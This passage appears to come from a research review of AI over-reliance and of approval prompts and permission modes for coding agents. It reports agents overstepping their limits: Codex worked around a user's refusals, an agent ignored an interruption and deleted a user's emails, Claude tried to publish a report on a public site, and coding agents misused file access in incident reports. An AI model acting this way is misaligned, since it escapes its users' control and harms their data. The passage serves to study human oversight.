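On the logic questions, the highlighted and implied versions significantly reduced over-reliance. With these versions, people also seemed to ignore more good advice, though this could have been chance. The disclaimer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and was the only version that significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed.

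None of the versions improved that ratio for the jars. The implied version again made people less likely to follow bad advice, but by the broadest measure it also made them ignore more good advice. People also took significantly longer to use it. The highlighting made people think less of the advice and had the least effect on reliance. This may be because a word can have a low probability even when the claim isn't doubtful, for example when the probability is split between two synonyms.

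Everyone in this experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, so even the control group had a forcing function. Bo and colleagues therefore measured the effect of adding each version to this forcing function, which may be smaller than the version's effect alone. People got 36% of the logic questions right by themselves and 46% with advice, but would have got 62% if they had chosen correctly whenever either their own answer or the advice was right.

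### When an explanation helps

Asking the assistant to give its reasons may not help people spot bad advice. In the meal experiment, the advice always came with reasons, and most people still followed it when it was wrong. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People may take an explanation as a sign of competence without examining it.

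*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) applies the cost-benefit account of over-reliance to explanations. In its first study, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the people also saw the AI's route highlighted, and this route went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

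Over-reliance rose as the mazes got harder. The highlighted route reduced it only on the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where it also made people more accurate. Looking for a place where a coloured line crosses a wall saves a lot of work on a large maze, but little on a small one, where people can find the exit themselves almost as easily as they can check the AI's route. The researchers had expected the highlighting to help on medium mazes too, but it didn't, so the saving may need to be large to reduce over-reliance.

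The form of the explanation matters for the same reason. Directions such as "left, up, right" describe the same route, but people have to trace them through the maze. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarises the whole series of studies as showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they are easy to digest.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two more tests of this kind, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar. The idea was that leaving out part of an explanation might make people think harder. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

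These results may not carry over to a chatbot's ordinary explanations. In the mazes, every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, but a mistake in a chatbot's explanation may be no easier to see than one in its answer. An assistant that adds up a column could instead highlight the cells it included, so that a missing row stands out.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

People respond strongly to how certain an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases: 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages it lists are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. Welzel and Vincent also cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not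 sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the exact wording.

The effect of hedging looks much smaller in the real conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, perhaps because a hedge is easier to miss in a long answer than in a one-line reply. In technical conversations, hedging was more closely linked to users checking the answer than to users challenging it, possibly because a hedge invites a follow-up question.

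Getting users to respond to an assistant's doubt is useful only if the assistant expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. As an invented example, suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and users accept 90% of its plain answers and 40% of its hedged ones. The table compares an assistant that never hedges with two that each hedge 25 answers. One hedges 15 of the wrong answers and 10 right ones, while the other hedges at random.

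| | No hedging | Well-aimed hedging | Random hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Total mistakes | 26 | 23.5 | 33.5 |

Hedging reduces over-reliance whether it is random or aimed at wrong answers, but random hedging leaves users worse off than no hedging. Hedging aimed at wrong answers helps only a little, because users also reject many right answers. Experiments in which researchers choose which answers to hedge can show how people react to doubt, but designers also need to know how often the real model hedges when it is wrong.

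### Evidence beside the answer

Showing sources seems to work better than showing explanations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues report that in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, sources that people could verify reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Few other changes have done both. But Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the claim, so people may trust an answer more because it has a link, even if they never open it.

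PaperTrail is an attempt to make sources easier to check. It splits both the assistant's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, then matches the answer's claims to the papers'. When the user clicks a claim in the answer, a side panel highlights the matching claim from the papers and its evidence. Teal cards show claims from the papers that the answer included, and red cards show relevant claims that it left out.

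Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 NASA researchers and engineers, who each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on missions to Mars. Each person used PaperTrail for one text and a simpler interface for the other, which linked sentences to passages in the papers, as many commercial assistants do.

| Average | Simple source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
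| Similarity of the final text to the AI draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

With PaperTrail, trust and usability fell significantly, but the amount of editing hardly changed. The researchers suggest three explanations. People may have put their effort into learning the new interface, leaving less for editing. They may have trusted the model less but the system as a whole more, because it was so open about its evidence. Or PaperTrail may have made some people more trusting and others less, so that the changes in their behaviour cancelled out.

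The participants' comments fit the first explanation best. More than half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per text, and some complained that the system was slow. One said the lack of time made them depend on the AI more and check less. Another found the screen too cluttered for a small laptop.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of over-reliance. The researchers didn't plant errors, and someone who checked a paragraph and found it correct had no reason to change it. One participant questioned the assistant about the accuracy of its responses but made no edits, so by this measure that person relied on the AI completely.

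### Values and similarity bars in writing tasks

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested a change that doesn't interrupt the writer. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, with GPT-4o suggesting up to ten words at a time. Before writing, some saw bar charts of the AI's supposed views on subjects such as family, work and religion, based on its answers to 15 survey questions.

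Among people who saw only charts of the AI's answers to a values survey, the AI wrote 24% of the final text, compared with 36% among people who saw no charts. The first group's texts were also less alike. Two other groups took the survey themselves before seeing the charts, and one of them saw their own answers beside the AI's. The AI's share of the text did not fall significantly in either of these groups.

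The main result is hard to interpret because the two groups differed in task order as well as in whether they saw charts. People who saw no charts filled in the survey before writing, whereas the successful group filled it in afterwards. A fairer comparison is with the group that did the survey and then saw only the AI's views, which showed no significant drop. The statistical test also treated each person's two texts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

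The charts may help people write in their own voice, which is worthwhile, but using fewer of the AI's words isn't the same as catching its mistakes. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the charts, and a text about someone's favourite food has no right answer.

Welzel and Vincent built an editor in which writers paste any AI text they use, and bars beside the draft show how closely it matches that text in features such as wording and structure. Four students tried it. One worked to lower the bars, while another concluded from them that they could rely on the AI more. With so few users and no comparison group, the test can't show whether the bars change behaviour overall.

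Their larger experiment, with 47 people, suggests another approach, which is to give partial help instead of a complete answer. When people saw a complete AI answer to a question about a short story, their own answers shared more vocabulary with it than answers by people who hadn't seen it. When they saw only bullet points for a creative task, the overlap hardly changed. The tasks also differed, so the kind of help may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits with the GPT-4o results, in which people followed bad advice less often when the answer was only implied and they had to finish the reasoning themselves.

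### Changes in behaviour and changes in trust

| Change | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, wait or ask | Fewer | Probably slightly more | Feels more complex; 30 seconds a question if people wait |
| Questions about a plan | No clear change | No clear change | Extra questions, but no measured rise in workload |
| Disclaimer | Fewer on logic questions | Fewer on logic questions | One more sentence to read |
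| Highlighted words | Fewer on logic questions | Perhaps more | Lower opinion of the advice |
| Implied answer | Fewer | Perhaps more | More time |
| Highlighted route | Fewer on the hardest mazes | Not clear, but accuracy rose there | Needs a task with checkable steps |
| Claim-by-claim evidence | Not measured | Not measured | Less usable |
| Chart of AI values | Not measured | Not measured | One more screen |

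Trust and behaviour didn't always change together. PaperTrail lowered trust without changing how much people edited. The forcing designs in the meal experiment changed what people chose, but average trust didn't fall significantly. A company that judged its interface by a trust survey could therefore keep or drop the wrong changes.

### Longer use and better models

Most of these experiments lasted about ten minutes to an hour for each participant, so they can't show whether the effects last. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer. A 30-second wait could also lose its effect once people use the time to read their email. But PaperTrail might work better after a week, once users have learned the interface.

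The high error rates in these experiments also make friction seem more worthwhile than it would be in everyday use. The simulated AIs were wrong 20% or 25% of the time, GPT-4o's advice was bad about half the time, and three of the five plans contained errors.

The meal experiment gives a rough idea of how much the error rate matters, assuming the 30-second wait reduces over-reliance from 64% to 48% whatever that rate is. Over 100 questions, people spend 50 minutes waiting. If 25 answers are wrong, they avoid following 4 of them, which is about 12 minutes of waiting for each one avoided. If only 5 are wrong, they avoid following 0.8, or about an hour of waiting for each. They may also reject about 5 more right answers, so they could make more mistakes than before.

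A wait before the AI's answer might reduce over-reliance less with a better model, because people who rarely see an error may stop using the wait to think. Thinking first had a good chance of helping in the meal experiment, because people without AI got about half of the misleading meals right. It will help less when a model fails on a question the user couldn't have answered alone. Evidence the user can check would probably be more useful in those cases.

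Some friction could still be worthwhile with a better model if the system applied it selectively. Suppose 5 answers in 100 are wrong, and the assistant can pick out 10 doubtful answers that include 3 of the wrong ones. Making people wait only for those 10 would take 5 minutes in total and prevent them from following bad advice about once for every 10 minutes of waiting. That rate is slightly better than with the error-prone AI in the experiment, but the wait is worthwhile only where a mistake would waste more than 10 minutes of the user's time.

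## Do approval prompts keep users in control of AI agents?

Approval prompts give users only weak control. They let people stop an agent before it acts, but most people approve nearly every request, including some they should refuse. In one test with 1,053 people, only about one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. This is partly because people pay less attention as prompts repeat, but they also approve unwanted actions when the prompts are few and plainly worded.

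### What a prompt asks of the user

When an agent wants to run a command, the user has to work out what the command will do, remember what they asked for, and decide whether the two match. The approval prompt may give them little help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Codex had to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the result. One of the options approved the command and also stopped Codex from asking about later edits made with the same tool.

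Short commands can be even harder to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script does, and the prompt doesn't show what is in the script.

Reading every prompt also takes time. As an invented example, suppose careful reading takes 15 seconds per prompt and catches 80% of dangerous commands, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Users would then spend about 5.2 hours reading for each dangerous command they caught. That is worthwhile only if approving a dangerous command does more harm, on average, than losing 5.2 hours. The harm may be smaller than that for someone with good backups, but it is almost certainly greater for someone whose agent can reach a company's live database.

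Users can save time by choosing which commands to read, and many developers do something like this. If users could tell at a glance that 900 of the 1,000 commands were harmless, reading the other 100 would take them about half an hour for each dangerous command they caught. But they can't tell at a glance whether "python3 setup.py" is harmless, and even a command that only reads a file can expose a password.

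### Why people miss rare dangers

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30%. They had learned that the answer was nearly always "no", so they gave up looking sooner.

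Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their last answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared. In later experiments with harder images, many misses remained, so slips are only part of the problem. Approval prompts usually give users no chance to correct a slip, because the agent runs the command as soon as they say yes.

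Attention also fades when people see the same warning repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time someone saw a warning, then kept falling. It fell less when the warning's appearance changed.

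People might still recognise a warning and respond correctly even when their brains react to it less. To test this, researchers ran a three-week field experiment in which 102 students installed and ranked phone apps from an app store the researchers had built. They told the students to avoid any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The students passed a quiz on these permissions before they started.

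At first the students turned down 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design turned down 55%, and those whose warning kept changing appearance turned down 76%. Nothing bad happened to anyone in either group who installed a risky app, so some students may have concluded that the danger wasn't real, but that doesn't explain the gap between the groups.

The students saw only about five warnings a day, and more than a third of these listed a forbidden permission. Evidently, people can become habituated to prompts even when they see few of them and the danger is not very rare. A coding agent can produce more prompts than that in a few minutes, and nearly all of them are probably for safe actions.

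### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions, and suspects that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the requests were fine.

A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for Claude Code. If this is comparable with the later figure, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests.

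To measure over-reliance, Anthropic needed a request that people clearly ought to refuse. It paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous actually ran.)

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused dangerous commands, an over-reliance rate of about 86%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. An automated check stopped far more of the same commands.

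The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. This probably matters a lot, because 82.2% of software practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and some may reasonably have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let them destroy anything. The 13.6% is therefore probably lower than it would be among developers protecting their own work, but nobody knows by how much.

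The decline over a session is consistent with habituation, but it may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who saw that prompt after 50 others may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so the study gives no under-reliance rate.

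Some evidence suggests that harmful actions also get past prompts in real work. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Deleting rows from a live database counts as serious on the scale used. The share would be much lower among ordinary sessions, because Anthropic graded only sessions it already suspected were harmful.

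Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, since it was about to replace most of the prompts. But Willison, an outsider who wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims, agrees that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the rival coding tool Cursor, also say that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

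### Deciding in advance

If people tire of deciding case by case, one remedy is to let them decide once. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up in the evening. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The description of each action was in plain language and included any amount or recipient.

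One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It let eight through and passed ten to the user, including all seven unwanted ones. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five of the necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

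| | Approve each action | Automated review first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules cut the number of prompts but gave weaker protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people with rules than among people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than in the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead in every group.

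Most of the 140 rules left the decision to a later prompt, with 114 set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The 35 people in this group faced 245 unwanted actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of these and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

People with rules approved each of the seven actions more often than the other groups did.

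| Approved when prompted | Approve each action | Automated review first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
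| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this gap could be due to who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about it, so the prompts went to more permissive people. But this can't explain why the whole group blocked less, because the 40% in the first table includes everything that "never" rules stopped.

Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because people with rules spent about 9.0 seconds on each prompt, compared with 7.9 seconds for people who approved every action. The rarity of unwanted actions also doesn't seem to be the reason. These actions made up 7 of the 18 prompts in one group and 7 of the 10 in the other, yet the group with the higher share approved slightly more of them. Perhaps people felt safer because a model or a rule had already dealt with the other actions, but Yan's experiment can't test that.

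Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. But the extra recruits didn't create the effect. Among the people recruited earlier, the rules group and the case-by-case approval group already differed by 25.0 points, though the rules group then had only 16 people.

A more basic problem is that Yan counted an action as unwanted if the assigned tasks didn't call for it. Most people in every group approved one such action, the call to the airport, and may have been glad of it. Participants' stated preferences are better evidence that some approvals were mistakes. Before the simulated day, they had said how they wanted the assistant to handle a set of example actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had answered "never" for an unwanted action and later got a prompt about it. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

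People may choose "ask" because it seems to commit them to nothing. In the simulated day, "never" was the ideal rule for private information, because no necessary task required any. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Those who chose "ask" couldn't know which tasks would come up, so it was reasonable to keep the choice open. But they then decided one action at a time, when each action looked harmless enough.

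The participants didn't notice that the rules protected them less. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, and their ratings of effort and understanding didn't differ reliably.

Rules might still save effort over time, because people had to set all four only once, which took about half a minute. In a real product, though, software would also have to recognise which actions each rule covers. In Yan's simulation of "never" rules, a prototype that uses a language model for this failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

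### How people get rid of prompts

Many Claude Code users have reduced or removed their prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command, and another 43% have a rule such as "allow anything run with Python". A rule like that is barely narrower than allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

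Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring".

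These answers are self-reported, and many respondents probably overestimate how careful they are. The researchers also recruited partly through social media and their own contacts, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. But the survey suggests that people pay more attention to some requests than to others. Three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. Someone who approves nearly everything can therefore still be paying attention to a few requests.

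Refusing a request may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal another way. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new approach respected them. They had presumably meant to rule out a whole approach, but could refuse only one command at a time.

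Experienced users seem to monitor the agent instead of approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic analysis of Claude Code use up to early 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

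That may be a sensible way to supervise, but the figures don't show that it's safer. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In these cases users were mostly trying to get better work from the agent, not to stop a dangerous act. An interruption also helps only if the user is watching and the agent obeys, and the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails did not obey. Experienced users may also have differed from the start, since people who like autonomous agents are more likely to reach 750 sessions.

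Incident reports show what can happen when nobody checks. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described real harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The researchers identified the user's review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of the reports, approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. (Some reports involved both.)

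Automatic approval was therefore a factor in 28% of the reports, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 25% for the share of sessions that start with prompts off. The two figures cover different products and periods, and users who never see a prompt may take on different work, but the comparison doesn't clearly show that sessions without prompts produce more than their share of reported trouble. Zhong and colleagues also list failures of the model in 168 reports and of the agent's other safeguards in 218, so better prompts would address only part of the problem.

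### The new default in Claude Code

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by making auto mode, with its automated check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. It left pinned defaults alone, but other users who had chosen a different default could get a one-time prompt offering to switch them, which some may have accepted out of habit. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, to give their administrators time to review the change. In late October, Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

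The new default spares users many decisions but requires them to know more about modes. Auto mode ignores rules as broad as "allow anything run with Python", but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A user who wrote such a rule months ago may have forgotten it. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, which is an indirect mode change.

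Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, even though 86% of people in the tester study approved a dangerous command. The advice makes sense if people review a few actions they know to be important better than they review a long series of routine ones, but the study didn't examine whether they do.

### Too many prompts, or the wrong question?

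This evidence could mean that people can't supervise an agent command by command, however good the prompts are. The tester study supports this interpretation because most people approved the planted command even though it was clearly dangerous. The app store experiment also supports it, because the students knew which four permissions to refuse and still allowed more of them each week.

Another reading is that people could supervise an agent if the prompts came at a better moment and concerned something they could judge. Yan's experiment fits this reading better. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes is hardly enough to exhaust anyone, and the wording was plain, but people who decided case by case still approved 40% of the unwanted actions. A $12 insurance policy, for example, looks sensible by itself. To see that it goes too far, the user has to compare it from memory with the original request.

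Both readings are probably right, but about different situations. Fatigue matters most in long coding sessions with many similar commands. When there are only a few everyday actions, the bigger problem may be that people judge whether an action seems harmless instead of whether they asked for it. Showing fewer prompts would reduce fatigue but wouldn't correct that mistake.

Supporters of the second reading can point to Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. So users don't simply approve whatever they are shown. A plan comes before the work starts, is usually in ordinary language, and concerns the user's goal, which the user knows better than anyone.

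But the figure doesn't show that people are good at catching dangers in plans, because nobody planted a dangerous step in these plans and counted how many users noticed it. Users may reject a plan only because they want a different design or have thought of something to add. Plans may also be wrong far more often than commands. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing, users who checked both equally carefully would produce these rates.

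A plan also can't include steps the agent only decides on later. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check stopped it. A user could have read the original plan carefully and found nothing wrong.

Zhong and colleagues would therefore move most of the review to the end. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen a list of the files it added, changed or deleted. The user then judges the effects of the commands instead of the commands themselves. The agent can also inspect and undo the effects of its own commands, and it corrected hidden damage in 8 of 11 test tasks. In the other three, it took the harmful changes to be part of the job. Those changes still needed the user's approval, but the tests don't show whether a real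 user would have noticed them in the list.

Reviewing afterwards works only for changes that the user can undo. Users can't undo an agent's reading of a password or reliably take back an email, so the prompt has to come before such actions. YoloFS, for example, still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. Users will probably give these prompts more thought if they haven't already answered 50 others, but the students in the app store experiment became careless with about five prompts a day.

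## What does design guidance recommend, and how well is it tested?

Design guidance mostly recommends showing people what state a system is in, warning them when it changes and letting them undo mistakes. Researchers have tested some of this advice in text editors and flight simulators, but they have rarely counted the mistakes people make when using AI assistants. They have mostly checked guidelines for AI products by asking designers whether the guidelines are clear and relevant, or by asking users which of two products they would prefer. Aviation regulators and the European Union have turned some of this advice into law.

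### Norman's rules for slips

In *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman derived design rules from slips, in which someone means to do the right thing but does something else. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarises his remedy for each kind of slip. Mode errors call for better feedback about the state of the system. Capture errors, in which a habit takes over, call for command sequences that don't overlap. The Therac-25 operator made a capture error when she typed "x" because most of her patients had X-rays.

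Norman advised designers to avoid modes where possible, mark the remaining ones distinctively, and give different modes different commands, so that a command in the wrong mode does no harm. Course notes from the University of Calgary also recommend that users' actions differ clearly between modes. That's hard in a chat assistant, where the command is nearly always a typed sentence followed by Enter, but a designer can still require a different action for the dangerous step. In the invented shop assistant, a second press of Enter approved a plan the user hadn't read. A button labelled "Delete 40 records" that responds only to a click would prevent this.

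Classifying slips shows which errors people make, but not whether the remedies work. Sellen and colleagues later provided some evidence on remedies by testing their pink screen and foot pedal. Norman's rules also do little about over-reliance, because a slip is an unintended action and someone who accepts a wrong answer means to accept it.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the trouble with automation was inadequate feedback rather than overuse. In one of his cases, a Boeing 747's autopilot compensated for a loss of engine power until it reached its limits, which left the crew little time to work out what was wrong. An AI agent that works around three failed commands and reports only that it finished also hides early signs of trouble.

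### Eighteen guidelines for AI products

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed 168 recommendations from industry, the press and research into 18 guidelines. Several concern controls. For example, designers should make it easy to dismiss unwanted help and correct mistakes, and should give users global settings for what the system monitors and how it behaves. None is specifically about showing which mode is active.

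The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products, such as email filters, voice assistants and music recommenders. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, they had 785 responses:

- 313 cases where the product followed the guideline
- 277 cases where it violated the guideline
- 89 cases in between
- 106 cases where the guideline didn't apply

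The guidelines are evidently relevant to many products, and practitioners can use them to find faults. But nobody counted users' errors, so the study doesn't show that the 277 violations did any harm.

The method may also have weakened some useful advice. An early draft included a guideline about telling users when to take control. The team found few products that did this and merged it into a broader guideline about what a system should do when it's uncertain. Pilots have had serious trouble taking over from automation, so the scarcity of examples could just as well mean that products were missing something important.

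Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, asked ordinary users about the same guidelines. They ran a separate survey for each guideline, with 1,300 participants in total. Participants read about two fictional office products, one that followed the guideline and one that violated it, and said which they preferred and why. Some read that the AI worked well, and others that it worked badly. Two surveys were unusable because the difference between the products wasn't noticeable enough, which left 16.

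People who preferred the product that followed the guideline often said it gave them more control or seemed more reliable. Some chose the other product, most often because they worried about privacy and trust. In most surveys, the effect of following the guideline didn't detectably depend on how well the AI worked. These results help a company predict what customers will like, but liking a design is a poor guide to its effect on errors. In the meal experiment, for example, the people who were best at resisting wrong advice tended to like the system less.

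Microsoft still recommends its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, which directs product teams to a library of examples and a workbook for deciding which guidelines to apply. Guideline 2, the most relevant to over-reliance, is to help users understand how often the system may make mistakes. One example from practitioners was a music service that introduced its suggestions with "we think you'll like". Putting the same hedge on every suggestion can't help users tell good suggestions from bad ones. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand is more specific.

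### Newer guidance on modes and interfaces

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) lists 14 heuristics, or rules of thumb, one of which covers modes. Under this heuristic, the display should show the current mode, what the system is trying to do in that mode, how it works there, and what would make it switch. The mode indicator should always be visible, and users should get a clear notice when the mode changes.

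By this standard, a status bar that reads "auto mode" is incomplete unless it also shows that repeated blocked actions will return Claude Code to manual approval. The pilot flying Asiana 214 would have benefited from the same kind of information about the autothrottle.

Jalaeian and colleagues derived the heuristics from 120 articles. Eight practitioners tried an early version on five designs, and another 13 each used a revised version to evaluate two technologies. The researchers changed the wording after each round, but they say the heuristics still need testing in practice. Some may be very hard to satisfy. One requires the display to show when the system has misread the world, even if the system can't detect this itself.

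*Interface Framework for Human-AI Collaboration within Intelligent User Interface Ecosystems* (Andru and Saksena, 2026) offers a way to choose among eight types of interface, from a one-line prompt bar to a full canvas. A product team first assesses the risk of the task, including legal requirements and how a mistake would affect the business. It then rates how complex the workflow is, how independently the AI should act, and how much reasoning the task needs. The framework recommends the prompt bar for simple, low-risk questions and a split screen or canvas, where users can see and change more, for complex work.

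Twelve designers of marketing products developed the framework in three workshops, and eight marketers then tried a prototype in 90-minute interviews. For risky tasks, the marketers preferred buttons and menus, which they found more predictable than an AI acting by itself. The study did not measure errors or workload.

The framework could also cause mode confusion. In one of its worked examples, a marketer choosing the audience for a shoe campaign passes through five of the eight interface types. The marketers in the interviews saw the prompt bar as AI-led and the canvas as user-led. If the same request produces a suggestion in one and an action in the other, the user must keep track of two modes, even if the screen changes smoothly.

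### Rules with legal force

Since 2006, US certification rules for large airliners (section 25.1329 of the federal aviation regulations) have required manufacturers to minimise crew confusion about what the autopilot is doing. The system must show the current mode, any mode armed to take over, and automatic changes of mode. The position of a selector switch doesn't count as showing the mode, presumably because it shows what the pilot asked for, which may not be what the system is doing. Cursor's mode menu would have failed this requirement when it showed Agent while the model was still following Plan.

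Section 25.1302, added in 2013, requires flight-deck equipment to behave in ways that are predictable and unambiguous to the crew. The equipment must also let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage their own errors. Regulators approved the original A320 and 777 before these requirements existed. Manufacturers must now show compliance before a new type enters service, sometimes through simulator tests with pilots. Vendors of coding agents face no comparable certification of their permission modes.

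Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stop it, and disregard or reverse its output. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

Knowing that an aid can be wrong does little to stop people from over-relying on it. The students in Skitka's study knew this but still followed most of their aid's wrong instructions. A company that wants people to oversee its system effectively will have to do more than warn them.

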